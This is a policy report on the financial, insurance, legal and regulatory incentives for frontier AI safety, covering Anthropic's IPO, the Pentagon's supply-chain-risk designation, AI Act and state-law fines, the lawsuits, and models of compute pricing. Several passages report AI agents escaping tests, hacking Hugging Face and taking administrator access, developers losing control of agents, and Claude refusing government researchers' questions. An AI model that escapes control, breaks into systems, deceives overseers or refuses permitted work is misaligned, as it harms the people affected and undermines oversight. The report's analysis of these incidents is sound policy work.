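Investors paid more than the intended price range for Anthropic's shares only months after the company disclosed its break-ins. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, treats the price as a sign of strong demand. The doubts investors expressed were mostly financial. An investment manager told Krudy that the price was too high given the "many unknowns" about competition and the size of the market. An analyst quoted in WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) raised the possibility of an AI bubble and questioned whether spending on AI would pay off.

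Some analysts count safety failures as a financial risk. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents gain access to real systems and that could cost Anthropic money through lawsuits, regulation, security spending, slower deployment or a loss of trust among business customers.

Safety concerns could have lowered the price without preventing a successful sale. The Tech Portal notes that people were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion in early October, a third more than the final $1.5 trillion. But the Nasdaq index fell more than 11 percent over roughly the same period, and investors learned that Anthropic's growth had slowed. The price doesn't show how much of the remaining difference, if any, was due to safety concerns.

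Shareholders also have little power over Anthropic beyond selling their shares. According to The Tech Portal, the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share, and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders therefore can't force the company to spend more or less on safety. A low share price would make it more expensive to raise new money, but Anthropic doesn't urgently need any, because its cash and short-term investments are nearly twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within a year.

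### Exclusions and specialist insurance

Insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI with regulators in 49 US states, Bloomberg Law reports. All were for commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury and damage. A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, but few of the exclusions had reached policies. An exclusion for any claim "arising out of" AI output could remove cover for an accident in which AI played only a small part.

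Bloomberg Law argues that policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for cyberattacks or professional services, because insurers could apply them to AI claims too. But a traditional policy that doesn't mention AI may cover an AI accident by default.

Specialist AI insurance is filling some of the gaps. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* compares this with cyber insurance, where ordinary policies first covered attacks by default, then excluded them, and then a separate market developed. But some of the new AI policies cover only a model the customer has declared, and only when it is used for its declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most products built on a frontier model.

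An insurance exclusion doesn't necessarily reduce safety, because a company that loses its cover has to pay for its own accidents and so has more reason to prevent them, if it has the assets to pay. But no insurer then inspects its precautions, and victims may go unpaid if the company is small.

Developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI was considering paying claims from the roughly $60 billion that investors had given it. Anthropic was already using its own money towards a $1.5 billion settlement, which concerned copyright rather than an accident. Insurers feared very large court awards against young technology companies.

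A developer that pays claims from its own funds bears the whole loss, up to the value of its assets, so it keeps much of its incentive to be careful. It also judges its own risk. According to National Law Review, Anthropic told investors that its existing insurance cover may be too small and that it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI insurance at a reasonable price, or at all.

### Why insurers can't yet price safety

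An insurer can reward safety through its premiums if it can estimate how much each precaution reduces expected claims. In the earlier example of a $10 billion failure, the first $100 million of safety spending lowers the probability from 10 percent to about 3.7 percent. An insurer covering the full harm could reduce the premium by about $630 million, so the spending would be worthwhile for the developer. With only $300 million of cover, the same precautions would save about $19 million in premiums, which is too little to justify the spending.

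Insurers also need to know how likely a catastrophe is, which they normally estimate from past claims. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. Those 20 years are consistent with any annual probability up to about 14 percent per developer, at the 95 percent confidence level. A fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.4 billion, and the insurer could not tell which developer is safer. Developers also replace their models so often that past claims may concern a product that no longer exists.

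Insurers may face many AI claims at once, even when they know the average loss. If an insurer covers 1,000 unrelated businesses, each with a 1 percent chance of an accident in a given year, it can expect about ten claims a year and is very unlikely to face 30. If all 1,000 use the same AI model, the insurer could have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in one year because of a single fault. The average is the same, but the insurer must have enough money for the bad year. This is one reason Anthropic doubts that even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

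Insurers could still use inspections, test results and near misses to compare developers. The summer's break-ins provide some information of this kind.

### The Pentagon's penalty for safety limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two sides later disagreed over the contract's terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

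On 3 March 2026, after talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government could then prohibit its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts, with different results.

In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unlawful and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI. In September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law behind that designation does not require hostile intent. The court thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might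 refuse to cooperate when lives were at stake, because Claude had refused to answer some government researchers' questions and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation.

Whether this was a penalty for safety depends partly on which court is right. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court found the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company advocated for AI safety. But the term concerned a safety limit, so Anthropic still lost business by refusing it. A buyer may also have good reason to avoid a product that could stop working in an emergency. Even so, the Pentagon went further than an ordinary dissatisfied customer, who would just have switched suppliers.

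Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation. No court has confirmed that estimate. The original contract was worth little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so most of the claimed loss must come from other business. Mondaq notes that contractors don't have to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Some may still choose another model to avoid the risk. The dispute may also have attracted customers who like the limits.

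On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because the court has reversed decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion remained in force in the meantime.

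On 20 November, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's shares were trading at about $88 that morning, down from a close of $97.17 the day before. They had fallen from their first-day opening price of $111.50 before he spoke, so his remarks can't explain the whole decline.

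The Pentagon stood to benefit directly from the removal of Anthropic's limits, and it had legal powers that most customers lack. Most of the people the limits protect, such as those the government might otherwise watch, have no contract with Anthropic to cancel. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. A rival considering similar limits would therefore have to consider that it might lose military contracts, as well as other customers that work for the Pentagon.

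## Fines and lawsuits, and what developers did in response

In 2025 and 2026, the European Union and three US states gave their regulators new powers over frontier AI. As of early December 2026, these powers do not appear to have led to any fines against frontier developers, although Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over copying books.

### Duties and maximum fines

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and puts extra duties on providers of the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its most serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, although models already on sale have until August 2027. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The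 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to:

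- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model
- send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models inside the company
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger

Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework. The law sets no minimum for how safe a model must be or how much a developer must spend. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its framework, makes a false statement about it or fails to report an incident.

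New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It covers only models that cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same two maximum fines as in New York. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that this requirement begins only in 2028.

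The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Gan notes that it sets no penalties. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the Accord's four commitments. Each company will monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

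| Rules | Start | Maximum fine | Equivalent revenue at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | 7.5 minutes, then 22.5 |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | 7.5 minutes, then 22.5 |
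| White House Accord | September 2026 | None | None |

The last column uses OpenAI's reported run rate in September 2026. This exaggerates the EU fine for a company growing this fast, because the AI Act bases the fine on turnover from the previous financial year. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI expected to end that year at a run rate above $20 billion, so its full-year revenue was presumably lower. Three percent of $20 billion is $600 million, which OpenAI would earn in about three days at its September 2026 rate.

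US lawmakers considered much larger fines. SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model with $1 billion in compute costs, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 once had a maximum fine of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York also cut its fines to a tenth of their original size between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature.

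### When a fine is worth risking

Suppose a developer with revenue of $70 billion a year can avoid a two-week delay by skipping a required test. By the earlier estimate, such a delay would cost a company of about this size up to $930 million. The largest EU fine, $2.1 billion, would outweigh that gain only if the developer thought it had more than a 44 percent chance of having to pay. A $1 million fine would not outweigh it even if the developer were certain to pay.

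The state fines may still matter for duties that cost little to meet, such as publishing a document. A small fine and some embarrassment could be enough to make a large developer publish. A violation could also help a victim's lawyers or persuade legislators to pass a stricter law.

A restriction on sales can be much more expensive than a fine. If the same developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a ban there would cost it about $38 million a day, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. They would continue until the developer fixed the problem. Its European customers might also move to a rival and stay there, whereas a fine does not affect a company's market share. This matters most to a company racing its competitors, and even a short ban could remove much of the value of a model that will be out of date in six months.

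The power is useful only if developers believe the Commission would use it. A ban would hurt European businesses that rely on the model, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* notes that even investigating the two companies could increase tensions with the Trump administration. The Commission could start with a narrower restriction, such as keeping a new model off the market until its provider completes a particular test, which would disrupt customers less because they could keep using the older model.

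### What regulators find out

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many near misses. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, which the law describes as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers narrowed some of the categories to incidents that caused actual harm, according to the legislature's analysis.

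Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside California's disclosure rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53, which the company had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. Its proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal apparently would not cover an agent that broke into only the developer's own systems. California alleges that OpenAI's agents did this once and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

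That allegation appears in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which also claims that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened. Reporting requirements don't help much with incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

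European regulators have also had trouble finding out about incidents. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

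Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing unless the model escapes and affects the EU market. On this reading, two developers could run the same careless test and only the one whose model escaped would face a penalty. The Commission would also be unable to act before anyone is hurt.

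The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's sources expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January.

Employees may be the best source of information about problems that stay inside a company. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and lets those employees sue over retaliation. But it protects only employees whose job is to address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the legislature's analysis, contractors lost this protection while the bill was under consideration.

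### California's case against OpenAI

California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company. The complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (activity that endangers the public at large). Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that its public assurances about safeguards were misleading.

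According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major developer had found. He also pointed to the safeguards and technical reports OpenAI had produced since July.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the total will depend on how a court counts violations. Counting each of 80 losses of control once would bring it to $200,000, or about 90 seconds of OpenAI's revenue, while counting every person who saw a misleading statement about safety could bring it to billions. There is precedent for a total between these amounts. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson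 & Johnson for misleading marketing of a medical implant, at $1,250 per deceptive communication.

The other remedies Bonta seeks could affect safety spending more directly. He wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models and test them in secure environments, which OpenAI would then have to pay for whether or not it was profitable. He also wants the court to take away any profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

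California also has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. Those based there attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's decision to sue OpenAI anyway probably makes its future threats more believable.

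Such a lawsuit could lead developers to say less about safety. If California can use OpenAI's assurances against the company, cautious lawyers will advise other developers to make fewer of them. But the same principle could give the White House Accord some force. Although the Accord has no penalties, a company that claimed to follow it but didn't might be liable for misleading the public.

### Chatbots and teenagers

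Families have had more success getting developers to change their products. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She claimed the product was defective and the company had failed to warn users of the danger. She also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms.

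In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California for product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also alleged that OpenAI had cut short the model's safety testing to release it before a Google product. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

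Both companies changed their products after the lawsuits. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and later began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter settings to teenagers. Character.AI went further in November 2025 and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Its chief executive said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, but the company still gave up business by restricting them.

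The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused these changes. The Federal Trade Commission started an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law in October that lets people harmed by such chatbots sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The companies also faced a lot of bad publicity. But all of these pressures concerned the same harm, so together they are fairly good evidence that developers respond when someone can make them pay.

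Unlike most AI accidents, the chatbot cases have identifiable victims and chat logs that record what the product told them. Lawyers still have to show that the chatbot contributed to a death that may have had several causes. Because the settlements are secret, it is hard for other developers to estimate what a similar failure would cost them.

Lawsuits of this kind were still increasing in late 2026. The Associated Press reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT hurts children and gives adults dangerous advice. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into the product and would continue to improve it.

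### Paying for copied books

AI developers can end up paying large sums when a harm is easy to prove, as Anthropic did in a copyright case. A group of authors sued the company in August 2024 for downloading pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on lawfully purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

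The authors did not need to show lost sales. US copyright law sets damages of between $750 and $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the copying was deliberate. For 480,000 works, damages could range from $360 million to $72 billion. The upper figure was more than five times the $13 billion Anthropic had raised that month, so the company had a strong reason to settle. The authors could also sue as a group and identify the copied books from lists of files.

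Someone harmed by a cyberattack would find it much harder to win such a case. They would have to prove that a particular model had helped the attacker, that the developer should have prevented this, and how much they had lost. If a million people each lost $50, few would have a reason to sue.

The settlement equaled more than three months of Anthropic's revenue at its August 2025 run rate of about $5 billion. By October 2026, the company could earn the same amount in a week. A fixed penalty therefore becomes a much weaker deterrent within a year at a company growing this fast.

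The threat of a penalty affected Anthropic's spending before the authors sued. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons". In early 2024, it hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning printed books. This is some of the most direct evidence that an expected penalty changed what an AI developer spent. But Anthropic kept its pirated copies, so it had not eliminated the risk. It also had an easy lawful alternative in buying books, while a developer worried about an agent escaping can't simply buy a solution.

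### Limits on liability and on state law

Some proposals would reduce the penalties for AI accidents. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals. In return, developers would have to publish technical information about their models. The bill would not protect a developer that acted recklessly.

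A reasonable argument supports this exchange. A doctor can check an AI tool's advice against the patient in front of her, and better information would help her do so. But she can't inspect how the developer trained the model or make it safer for everyone else. If she had to pay for errors she could not have noticed, the cost would fall on the person least able to prevent them.

Federal politicians have also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing many of these laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 remained in force, but by its own terms SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides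 it.

Uncertainty about whether a state law will last lowers the expected penalty for breaking it. If a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the law won't survive until the case ends, it will treat a $1 million fine as $600,000, even if the state is sure to catch it. It may also put off expensive changes until the law is settled.

Supporters of a federal override reasonably object to making companies follow 50 different sets of rules, but California, New York and Illinois have copied much of their laws from one another. California's SB 53 also lets the state accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. One good national law would probably be better than several state laws, but an override that replaced them with nothing would remove the few duties that exist.

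Political donations suggest that the industry takes legislation seriously. In 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to a political group that opposes many state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. Fines of $1 million are too small to explain donations of this size, so the donors are presumably more worried about what future laws might require.

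A stricter federal law is also possible. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board that could impose fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A single violation that lasted a year could cost $91 million. That is about 11 hours of revenue for a company earning $70 billion a year, but a daily fine gives the company a reason to fix the problem quickly. The Accord's signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn their commitments into law over time.

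### Frameworks and budgets

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted this practice voluntarily, but their reporting was inconsistent.

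California's SB 53 led to some new safety frameworks. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. More importantly, a developer that breaks its framework or lies about following it now risks a fine, whereas before it risked only criticism.

This also gives developers a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. SB 53 did nothing to prevent this, though there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would reduce this problem.

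In September 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI might have violated California's SB 53 by releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). California does not appear to have fined OpenAI over the claim. If the claim is correct, the state could collect at most $1 million per violation.

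None of this shows whether developers spent more on safety because of the law. The four laws require risk assessments, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, but they don't appear to make developers publish their safety budgets. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without learning whether its safety team had grown. In August, OpenAI promised to invest "significantly more" in stopping misaligned behaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times, but it gave no amount. California sued three months later, so the lawsuit can't have caused the promise, though the threat of one might have.

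Compliance probably costs a frontier developer little. If it takes 50 full-time employees who each cost $500,000 a year, the total of $25 million would be less than 0.04 percent of revenue at a company earning $70 billion, and less than 3 percent of the earlier rough estimate of Anthropic's annual spending on safety compute. However, if the company moved those 50 people from a safety research team and did not replace them, the law could lead to more documents and less research.

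Researchers could test whether SB 53 has a real effect by comparing developers just above and just below its revenue threshold of $500 million. If the law matters, the share of staff and compute devoted to safety should have risen more at developers above the threshold after January 2026. But very few companies are close to the threshold, and none of them publishes the necessary figures. Requiring all developers to report their safety staff and compute would be a small burden and would make such comparisons possible.

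### The burden on smaller companies

A rule that costs every company the same amount is hardest on small ones. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI products, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The upper figure is about a sixth of a year's sales for a company that sells €2 million a year, while a company that sells €70 billion a year takes in that much in a few minutes. These estimates concern AI used in areas such as hiring and credit, not frontier models.

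Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, is a warning about how large such effects can be. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the law took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, but others would have been useful. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent in the short term, and that the market for those suppliers became more concentrated, to Google's advantage.

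Large companies may also hold products back. In 2024, Meta said it would not release a new image-processing AI model in the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. Its main concern was privacy law, and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for their decisions. Still, European businesses could not use a model that was available to their competitors elsewhere.

These objections have less force against the state laws on frontier AI. The most demanding duties in California and Illinois apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model usually has no duties under these laws. The model's provider might pass on some of its compliance costs, but $25 million spread over $70 billion of sales would raise prices by less than 0.04 percent.

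The exemption also leaves out small companies, which can cause a catastrophe if their models are dangerous enough and have the fewest assets to pay for the damage. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such a company earlier than a revenue threshold, but someone would have to test the model first.

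## Pricing compute and AI services at their full cost

Fines and lawsuits penalize a developer only after someone has caught it breaking a law or causing harm. Raising the price of compute would affect every frontier developer without anyone having to prove anything in court. Higher prices could reduce how much people use AI, slow the development of new models, or lead developers to devote a larger share of their compute to safety. Any of these effects could occur without the others, so a developer might scale back its work without improving its safety.

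### Compute prices and the odds of disaster

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model rival developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race is its performance divided by the total performance of all the developers. A disaster costs everyone the prize and causes further losses as well. Each developer's performance p and safety s are

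p = B Xp^β

s = A Xs^α p^(−θ)

Here Xp and Xs are the compute the developer puts into performance and safety, A and B are how productive that compute is, and α and β are how quickly extra compute brings results. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. If s is 19, the odds are 19 to 1, or a 95 percent chance of avoiding one.

The parameter θ describes how much harder it is to keep a system safe as its performance improves. If performance rises by 1 percent and the developer does no extra safety work, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about θ percent. A negative θ would mean that better performance makes safety easier.

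Suppose compute becomes so expensive that a developer halves both kinds of work. This multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by

(1/2)^(α − θβ)

If α and β are both 0.5, the odds rise by about 19 percent when θ is 1.5 and fall by about 16 percent when θ is 0.5. When θ is high, the developer gains more safety from weaker performance than it loses by doing less safety work. In general, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher compute price makes identical rivals safer only if θ is greater than α/β. They found this pattern consistently when they solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, but they did not prove it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that limiting resources can help or harm, but in their model the effect depends on market size.

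Developers can also change how they divide their compute. For two identical developers, the model implies that

Xp / Xs = (β/α) × [(1 + s) / (2 + 4d) − θ]

where d is the loss from a disaster compared with the value of winning. The right-hand side grows with s, so developers that have become safer shift compute towards performance. The table shows what happens if the price of compute doubles, d is 1, and each developer starts with a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. In both cases the developers cut their total compute by about half.

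| | θ = 0.5, before | θ = 0.5, after | θ = 1.5, before | θ = 1.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on safety | 26% | 29% | 35% | 32% |
| Probability of disaster | 9.8% | 10.9% | 9.8% | 9.0% |

Developers spend a larger share on safety in the case where disaster becomes more likely, and a smaller share in the case where it becomes less likely. A government that raised the price of compute and then saw developers report a larger safety share could therefore wrongly conclude that disaster had become less likely.

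### Whether anyone has measured θ

Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ, and no accepted measurement seems to exist. The closest evidence they cite is a 2022 study by Anthropic researchers, in which models trained to be harmless improved with size about as quickly as models trained to be helpful. This is weak evidence that θ is low for everyday good behaviour, but the study varied model size, not compute, and did not cover catastrophic failures.

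A developer could measure θ directly by training models of increasing ability with the same amount of safety work and counting how often each one fails. Suppose performance doubles and the odds that an agent stays within its limits fall from 99:1 to 35:1. Then θ is about 1.5, because 99/35 is roughly 2^1.5.

The answer would depend on which failure is chosen and on the scale used to measure performance. A more capable chatbot may give bad legal advice less often, while a more capable agent has more ways to escape from a test. The same rise in the price of compute could then make small errors more common and catastrophes less likely.

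### Small subsidies and large ones

Cloud companies already give some developers discounts on compute, often as part of deals to invest in them. Jensen and colleagues find that a small discount for one developer can make disaster more likely, but a large enough discount brings the probability of disaster close to zero.

A small discount leaves the race close. The favoured developer spends part of the saving on performance, which makes its system harder to keep safe if θ is high, and its rival may neglect safety to keep up. If the discount is very large, the rival can hardly compete. When a developer has an even chance of winning, improving its performance by 1 percent raises that chance by about 0.25 percentage points. When it has a 95 percent chance, the same improvement adds only about 0.05 points. A developer that far ahead has little reason to improve performance further, and can use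 its cheap compute to avoid a disaster that would make it lose the prize.

This depends on the prize being fixed. If a better system is worth more, or if the developer wants advanced AI sooner for its own sake, it will keep pushing performance even without a serious rival. The policy would also leave one company in control of the technology, which has dangers that the model doesn't cover.

For a moderate discount, such as half price, it matters who receives it. When θ is low, and any developer could cause a disaster whether or not it wins, it is better to help the developer that is weaker at producing performance. When θ is fairly high, favouring the stronger developer is safer, because a bigger lead relieves the pressure on the leader. When θ is very high, giving no discount is safest.

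Giving a discount to the developer that fears disaster more can also backfire, because its reckless rival may respond by cutting back on safety. Giving the discount to the reckless developer is sometimes safer, because it relieves the pressure on that developer and the cautious one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Helping the cautious developer works best when the two differ greatly. For example, if only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is trivially easy, it is safer to help the other.

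### Fixed fees and fees per token

How a provider charges for its model can also affect its safety spending. Tsoy compares two kinds of fee that a downstream firm might pay. With a per-token fee, the price of each token (a word or part of a word that the model processes) includes the provider's profit. With what Tsoy calls a subscription, the firm pays a fixed sum and then only the running cost of each token. Flat monthly plans sold to consumers are different because they charge nothing for extra use.

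Tsoy finds that an AI provider invests more in safety when it charges its customer firms a subscription than when it charges them per token. A per-token fee raises a firm's cost per sale, so the firm sells less and loses business to its competitors. A fixed fee doesn't change how much it sells. With five firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale), each dollar the provider collects through a per-token fee reduces the firm's profit by about $1.17. If the provider and the firm have equal bargaining power, the provider can then collect about 43 cents of every dollar its safety work saves the firm, compared with 50 cents under a subscription.

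The provider's own spending can differ by more than that. In the earlier case where 100 of its training examples do as much good as 10 of a firm's, the provider collects about 27 percent less safety data under per-token fees. But the finished product is just as safe as long as the firms still do some safety training, because they make up the shortfall. If the provider does all the safety work and β is 1, total safety is about 5 percent lower.

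Charging only the running cost of each token is more accurate in a narrow sense, because the price reflects what the firm's extra use costs the provider, though not what it costs anyone else. Neither kind of fee would give the provider a reason to prevent harm to strangers when that harm costs its customers nothing.

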